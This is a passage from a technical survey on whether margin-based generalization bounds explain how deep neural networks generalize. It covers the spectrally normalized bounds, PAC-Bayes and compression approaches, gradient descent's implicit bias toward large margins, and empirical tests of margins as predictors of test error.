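In 2005 Srebro and Adi Shraibman compared bounds based on the rank, the trace norm and the max norm. Maximum margin matrix factorization had been posed as a semidefinite program, which standard solvers could handle only for matrices with a few hundred rows and columns. That same year Jason Rennie and Srebro replaced the program with a faster gradient method. On large sets of film ratings, their method predicted better than all nine methods in an earlier comparison.

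## Do margin bounds explain generalization in neural networks?

Deep neural networks raise the same puzzle as boosted trees, with many more parameters. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They then gave every training image a random label and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

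| Network | Parameters | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0 | 14.3% | 0 | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 0 | 47.6% | 0 | 89.5% |

Both runs use the same networks and images, so a bound that depends only on these must allow a gap of at least 90 points between training and test error in both, because that is the gap with random labels. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class matches random signs, is close to its maximum of 1 for such networks unless the bound restricts their weights. VC bounds are also uninformative, because they grow at least as fast as the number of parameters, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

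If training confined the networks to a small set of simple functions, the training error in the run with random labels should have been high, because a small set could not fit those labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses this point to reject the classical account.

As with boosting, a neural network's test error can keep falling after its training error reaches zero. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) trained the 19-layer network VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. Its training error was almost zero after 120 epochs (passes through the data), but its test error kept falling. Larger networks can also generalize better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 2,000 networks and found that deeper ones nearly always had a smaller gap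 between training and test error.

Bartlett's 1998 theorem bounded a network's error in terms of its margins and the size of its weights. It covered networks with bounded S-shaped units, but most modern networks use the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z and has no upper limit.

### A margin bound for deep networks

A network with ℓ layers multiplies its input by a matrix of weights A₁, applies the ReLU to every coordinate, multiplies by A₂, and so on. The last layer gives one score per label. The margin of an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label.

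Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measured each layer in two ways. The spectral norm sᵢ is the largest factor by which Aᵢ can lengthen a vector. The second quantity, aᵢ, adds up the lengths of the weight vectors that enter the units of the layer. Together they give the spectral complexity

C = s₁s₂…s_ℓ × ( (a₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (a_ℓ/s_ℓ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

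With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every threshold γ above 0 satisfy

test error ≤ margin loss at γ + a term of order RC ln m / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ) / n)

up to smaller logarithms, where m is the largest number of units in a layer. For a single layer with one output, C is just the length of the weight vector, and the bound is the one for hyperplanes.

The proof begins by covering the outputs of one layer, which means finding a finite list that has an entry within ε of every possible output. Maurey's lemma, the source of the small committees in Bartlett's earlier proof, shows that a short combination of simple matrices can approximate Aᵢ. If b is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the layer's inputs over all n examples, the logarithm of the list's size needs to be no more than about aᵢ²b²/ε².

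The next step composes the layers. An error in one layer's output passes through all the later layers. The ReLU cannot enlarge it, and a matrix can enlarge it by at most its spectral norm. If the errors from the ℓ layers may add up to ε at the final output, we can choose how to divide this allowance. Let tᵢ = b s₁…s_ℓ aᵢ/sᵢ, where b now refers to the network's inputs. A layer that receives the share cᵢ of the allowance adds (tᵢ/cᵢ)² to the logarithm of the list. The total is smallest when cᵢ is proportional to tᵢ^(2/3), and it then equals

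(t₁^(2/3) + … + t_ℓ^(2/3))³ / ε²

which is where the odd exponents in C come from.

In the last step, the sloped loss from the Rademacher proof for votes turns an output error of ε into a loss error of order ε/γ, where γ is the margin. A standard integral then converts the size of the cover into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

The product of spectral norms in C limits how far the output can move when the input moves. It has to be divided by γ to cancel the effect of rescaling the weights. Doubling every weight in a five-layer ReLU network multiplies all its scores and margins by 32 without changing any of its answers. The product of spectral norms also grows by a factor of 32, so the ratio stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound that didn't normalize the margin this way would be invalid, since anyone could shrink it by scaling up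 the weights.

The sum in C measures how many different directions each layer uses. The theorem also lets the user subtract a fixed reference matrix from each Aᵢ before computing aᵢ. The identity matrix is the natural reference for a residual network, whose layers make small changes to their inputs.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that some dependence on the product of spectral norms is unavoidable for the class of all networks with a given product, but they had no matching lower bound for the sum.

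### Real labels against random ones

They then tested whether spectral complexity reflects the difficulty of a task by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and no regularization.

The distributions of raw margins looked similar for true and random labels. When the margins were divided by spectral complexity and input size, those with random labels were clearly smaller. The normalized margins were also larger for easier datasets. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which many methods reach about 1% test error, had much larger margins than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but sorted into 100 classes, had margins about as small as those of CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the network did badly on it.

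Spectral norms grew throughout training, even though the gap between training and test error levelled off. Dividing the norms by the margin removed this growth. Similarly, boosting keeps adding classifiers to the vote while the normalized margins settle.

The experiment shows that the normalized margin can distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has memorized noise. It is less clear whether it can rank networks that have all learned something. Weight decay, for example, slightly improves the test error of many networks but had no visible effect on the normalized margins.

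### Noise, depth and compression

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) reached a similar bound by adding random noise to the weights, as in the PAC-Bayes argument for hyperplanes. PAC-Bayes bounds the error of the noisy copies, and the trained network has nearly the same error if the noise usually changes every score by less than γ/4.

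To find out how much noise is safe, let Uᵢ be the change to layer i, with spectral norm at most sᵢ/ℓ. The output then moves by at most

e R s₁…s_ℓ × (‖U₁‖/s₁ + … + ‖U_ℓ‖/s_ℓ)

The factor e appears because ℓ layers that each grow by a factor of 1 + 1/ℓ grow together by at most (1 + 1/ℓ)^ℓ, which is less than e. Larger margins allow more noise, and more noise means a smaller divergence between the noisy network and a distribution fixed in advance. The resulting term is of order

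(R s₁…s_ℓ / γ) × √( ℓ²m (‖A₁‖_F²/s₁² + … + ‖A_ℓ‖_F²/s_ℓ²) / n )

where ‖A‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The proof is much shorter than the one with covers, but the final version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues is never worse, apart from logarithms.

Both bounds grow with depth even if every spectral norm is 1. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, asked whether this growth is necessary. An earlier bound by Neyshabur and others used only the Frobenius norms, but it had a factor of 2^ℓ because removing each layer's ReLU by contraction doubles the bound. Golowich and colleagues removed the layers inside an exponential function and took the logarithm at the end. The factors of two then contribute ln(2^ℓ), which is proportional to ℓ, and a good choice of scale reduces this to a factor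 proportional to √ℓ. For 20 layers, the factor falls from about a million to about 6.

They also proved a bound that shrinks only as n^(−1/4) but does not depend on depth if the product of the layers' Frobenius norms stays bounded. They call this condition "quite restrictive in practice". For example, if every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product doubles with each layer.

Golowich and colleagues showed that limiting the spectral norms alone cannot give a bound independent of the network's size. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) shows that also limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer is enough. But this builds on a result for a single matrix with Frobenius norm at most B, where the number of examples needed for accuracy ε is exponential in B²/ε². For B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about 100.

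The next table compares the bounds for ten layers of 1,000 units, with every spectral norm and R/γ equal to 1. It gives the number of examples needed to bring each added term down to about 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the first case the matrices preserve all lengths, and in the second each layer passes on only a single direction.

| Bound | Layers that preserve all lengths | Layers that pass on one direction |
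|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| Golowich and colleagues | 10³¹ | 10 |

Norm bounds can therefore be tighter than parameter-counting bounds only when the layers rely on a few strong directions. Trained networks fall between the two cases, but their spectral norms are usually well above 1. For VGG-19, Arora and colleagues found that the best of the earlier norm bounds gave a complexity of about 10¹⁵, far more than the VC dimension.

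The product of norms has been blamed for making these bounds loose, because it assumes that every layer magnifies an error as much as it can. Trained networks shrink errors instead. When Arora and colleagues took the input to one layer of VGG-19 and added random noise a tenth as long as that input, the effect of the noise shrank quickly as it passed through the later layers.

Noise that dies out leaves room for compression. Their algorithm draws k random matrices M₁, …, M_k of ±1 entries before seeing the data. It replaces the weight matrix A with the average of ⟨A, Mⱼ⟩Mⱼ, where ⟨A, Mⱼ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each term has expected value A, so the average approximates A, much as a random committee approximates a vote. Only the k numbers ⟨A, Mⱼ⟩ depend on the data. If a network with q parameters, each taking one of r values, stays within γ of the original scores on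 the training examples, then its test error is at most

margin loss of the original network at γ + a term of order √(q ln r / n)

The method compressed some layers of VGG-19 far more than others. Layer 12 has 2.36 million weights but only about 23,000 effective parameters under the bound, while layer 6 has 590,000 weights and 3.5 million effective parameters. The seven layers for which Arora and colleagues give figures total 4.2 million effective parameters, or 84 per training image, even before including the depth and logarithmic factors they left out. The bound is orders of magnitude better than its predecessors but still vacuous. It also covers only the compressed network, because the proof does not guarantee that the original gives similar scores on new images.

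### Why training enlarges the margins

A margin bound explains good test error only if training finds networks with large margins, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether SGD does. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that plain gradient descent finds large-margin linear classifiers on separable data without explicit regularization.

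The usual loss for classification, the logistic loss, is close to exp(−y w·x) when the score is clearly right. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the examples, a longer w always reduces the loss further, so no finite w minimizes it and w grows forever. Each example pulls w towards its correct side with a force of about exp(−y w·x). When w has length 10, an example with a linear margin of 1 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with a margin of 2. Eventually only the examples closest to the hyperplane affect the direction of w. That direction is then a positive combination of these examples, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin hyperplane. AdaBoost concentrates on small margins for the same reason, but it changes one coordinate at a time and so favors the vote margin over the Euclidean one.

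The drift is very slow because the force shrinks exponentially as w grows, so the length of w increases only like the logarithm of the number of steps t. The gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks like 1/ln t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap.

This may explain why continued training can help after the training error reaches zero. Soudry and colleagues showed this pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

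| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubles, which looks like overfitting, but the validation error falls. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident about every image, including those it gets wrong, and the loss on those images rises. But accuracy improves by only 0.2 points after epoch 400, much less than boosting gained on the letters after its training error reached zero.

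The proof applies to networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the pattern of active units stays fixed. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended it to networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^ℓ, as in ReLU networks without offsets. Lyu and Li normalized the smallest training margin by dividing it by the ℓ-th power of the length of the vector of all weights. They proved that a smoothed version of this normalized margin never decreases once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. This result holds for gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and they proved a similar one for ordinary steps if the network is a smooth function of its weights.

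The weights converge towards directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for maximizing the normalized margin, but such a direction need not be a global or even a local maximum. Convergence is slow here too. In Lyu and Li's experiments on MNIST, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs with a constant step size. It reached about 0.0012 when they increased the step size as the loss shrank.

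Their normalized margin connects to the bound of Golowich and colleagues. The product of the ℓ layers' Frobenius norms is at most (‖w‖/√ℓ)^ℓ, where w is the vector of all weights, because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. Longer training raises the normalized margin and therefore lowers an upper limit on the bound, but that limit is still far too high to guarantee a useful error rate. The choice of algorithm also matters. In a linear example from Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, separated the training data but did not approach the maximum-margin direction.

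### Margins as predictors of test error

Even if a margin bound is vacuous, margins could still control generalization. If they do, networks with larger normalized margins should have smaller gaps between training and test error, whatever the constants in the bound are.

Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, tested this on 756 networks. They varied the width, regularization, learning rate and other settings, and corrupted 20% of the labels in some runs. For each network, they estimated the distance from every correctly classified training image to the decision boundary, at the input and at three hidden layers, and divided it by the spread of that layer's outputs. They summarized the distances at each layer with five numbers, including the median and quartiles, and used a linear regression on the logarithms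 of the resulting 20 numbers to predict the generalization gap.

| Networks | Range of the gap | Share of variation explained | Same, on networks left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 nine-layer networks, CIFAR-10 | 1 to 35 points | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 216 residual networks, CIFAR-10 | 6 to 13.5 points | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 324 residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 1 to 75 points | 0.97 | 0.96 |

On the nine-layer networks, the spectrally normalized output margins explained 73% of the variation. The hidden layers evidently contain information that the output margin lacks. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) similarly reports that, among 100 convolutional networks that differed only in the scale of their initial weights, those with larger normalized margins had lower test errors.

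These are the best results for margins as predictors, but they do not directly support the bounds. The regression learned its coefficients from other networks whose gaps were already known, whereas a bound has to be computed without that information. Networks with very different training errors are also easier to tell apart.

The 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues removed both advantages. They chose seven settings, such as depth, width and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and tried three values of each. They trained the resulting 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 until the training loss reached 0.01. With repetitions and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They then compared over 40 measures, none of which had coefficients to fit, by how often each ranked two networks in the same order as their generalization gaps. A rank correlation of 1 means the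 two orders always agree, 0 means they agree half the time, and −1 means they never agree.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | 23% |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | −0.26 | 37% |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | 41% |
| Inverse of the output margin | 0.12 | 56% |
| Path norm (a sum over all paths through the network) | 0.37 | 69% |
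| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.48 | 74% |
| The true gap with a little noise added | 0.71 | 86% |

The spectral bound predicts generalization worse than chance, and it is wrong on average within each of the seven settings. Deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps but larger spectral complexity, and more dropout also reduced the gap while the norms grew. The margin alone does slightly better than chance. It predicts the effect of depth well, with a correlation of 0.76, but predicts the wrong direction for dropout, with a correlation of −0.59. The theory requires a normalized margin, so the weak result for this unnormalized margin does not refute it. The spectral bound's failure is more serious because that bound includes the normalization.

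The best measures, which come from PAC-Bayes bounds, record sharpness, meaning how easily a small change in the weights raises the training error. But *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures in 1.6 million comparisons and found that averages like those in the table hide failures. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change under at least one set of conditions.

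### Accurate classifiers with small margins

In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter trained networks on increasingly large samples of MNIST and found that the weight norms grew so fast that several norm-based bounds increased with the number of examples, while the test error fell. Such bounds cannot explain why more data reduces test error, even if their constants are improved.

They also argued that the problem may lie in uniform convergence, which means bounding the gap for every classifier in a set at once. The proofs of the VC, Rademacher and covering bounds all rely on it. A simplified version of their example uses a linear classifier. In each input, one coordinate contains a weak signal equal to 0.01 times the label, and the other million coordinates contain random noise with a total length of about 2. One step of gradient descent from zero on 10,000 examples gives weights proportional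 to the sum of yᵢxᵢ.

The signals of all the training examples add up to contribute 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1 to the score in the correct direction. The products between the noise of different examples are each nearly zero, and together they move the score by about 0.4 either way. The score on a new example is therefore 1 ± 0.4, which has the wrong sign about 0.6% of the time. On a training example, the noise also matches its own copy in the weights, which adds 4, so the score is about 5.

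Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a sample exactly as likely as the original. But the classifier trained on the original sample scores about 1 − 4 = −3 on each reversed example, so it gets all 10,000 wrong. Its test error is 0.6%, and its error on the reversed sample is 100%. Any guarantee that training error and test error are close for every classifier in a set must therefore allow a gap of more than 99 percentage points, even if the set contains only the classifiers that training is likely to produce.

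The same example shows that a classifier can do well without a large margin. The maximum-margin hyperplane for this sample gives nearly equal weight to all the examples, so all of them are support vectors and the leave-one-out bound is 100%. Its linear margin is 0.022, which makes R²/γ² about 8,000, close to the size of the sample, and the main term of the Rademacher bound 1.8. Replacing the labels with coin tosses would raise the test error from 0.6% to 50%, but the margin would differ by only 12%, at 0.020.

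Vidya Muthukumar and co-authors studied this effect in 2021 for linear models with Gaussian inputs. They proved that when the inputs have enough coordinates, all training points become support vectors, and the support vector machine's solution is the shortest weight vector whose outputs exactly equal the numerical training labels. In some of these cases the classifier has a low test error even though its numerical predictions are nearly as bad as always predicting zero. This is possible because classification depends only on the sign of the score, which can be correct even when the score is tiny.

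One reply to Nagarajan and Kolter is that a guarantee only has to rule out a low training error with a high test error. In their example the error on the reversed sample is higher than the test error, which does no harm to a learner. Frederic Koehler and co-authors applied this idea to linear regression in 2021. They considered only predictors that fit the sample perfectly, which excludes cases like the reversed sample, and proved uniform bounds that explain when the shortest such predictor does well. Their bounds also account for how much the inputs vary in each direction. In the example above, the inputs vary 25 times as much along the signal as along any single noise coordinate, which the ratio R/γ does not reflect.

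Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had suggested another solution in 2020. Uniform convergence may fail for the trained classifier but hold for a simpler substitute that behaves almost the same on new data. In the example, the substitute could be just the signal part of the weights.

These replies show that uniform convergence can still work as a method of proof, at least for linear models, but they do not restore the explanation that classifiers are accurate because their margins are large compared with the size of the inputs. Both objections concern simple models, however, and neither shows that margins are unimportant in trained deep networks.

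### Non-vacuous bounds

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves more generally that if a class of networks can fit any labels, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained network can be close to the true error for every distribution. Suppose a network has been trained on a sample. The labels may come from a rule that the network has learned exactly, so its test error is zero. Or every possible image may have a label chosen once by coin toss, so the network is wrong on about half of new images. The sample and the network can be identical in the two cases, so the bound is the same. Since it must hold in the second case, it is loose in the first. Margin bounds are computed in this way, so a tight one would have to rely on assumptions about the data, or about how the training algorithm behaves on such data.

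Non-vacuous bounds for some networks have existed since 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy searched numerically for a distribution over networks with a small PAC-Bayes bound on MNIST. Their guarantee covers a network drawn at random from that distribution, not the trained network. Arora and colleagues objected that the bound reveals little about which properties of a network help it generalize. Later bounds of this type combined PAC-Bayes with compression and extended to larger image datasets. These bounds are smaller for networks with a short description, and none of them needs a margin.

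Work on norm bounds continued in 2025 and 2026, with more attention to what the norms should measure. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) exploits low-rank layers, where norm bounds could improve most. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether it helps to account for rescalings that change the weights but not the function. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) focuses on the quality of the representation the network computes rather than on the weights. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) studies shallow networks, which are much simpler than those used in practice.

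Despite this work, margin bounds do not yet give useful numbers for full-size networks. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalization, and says other bounds depend on constants that cannot be computed. The case for margins as a measure of generalization has not become stronger either. *Position* (2025) compares generalization measures, including the inverse margin, and argues that many are fragile because small changes in training that hardly affect a network's accuracy can change their values considerably.
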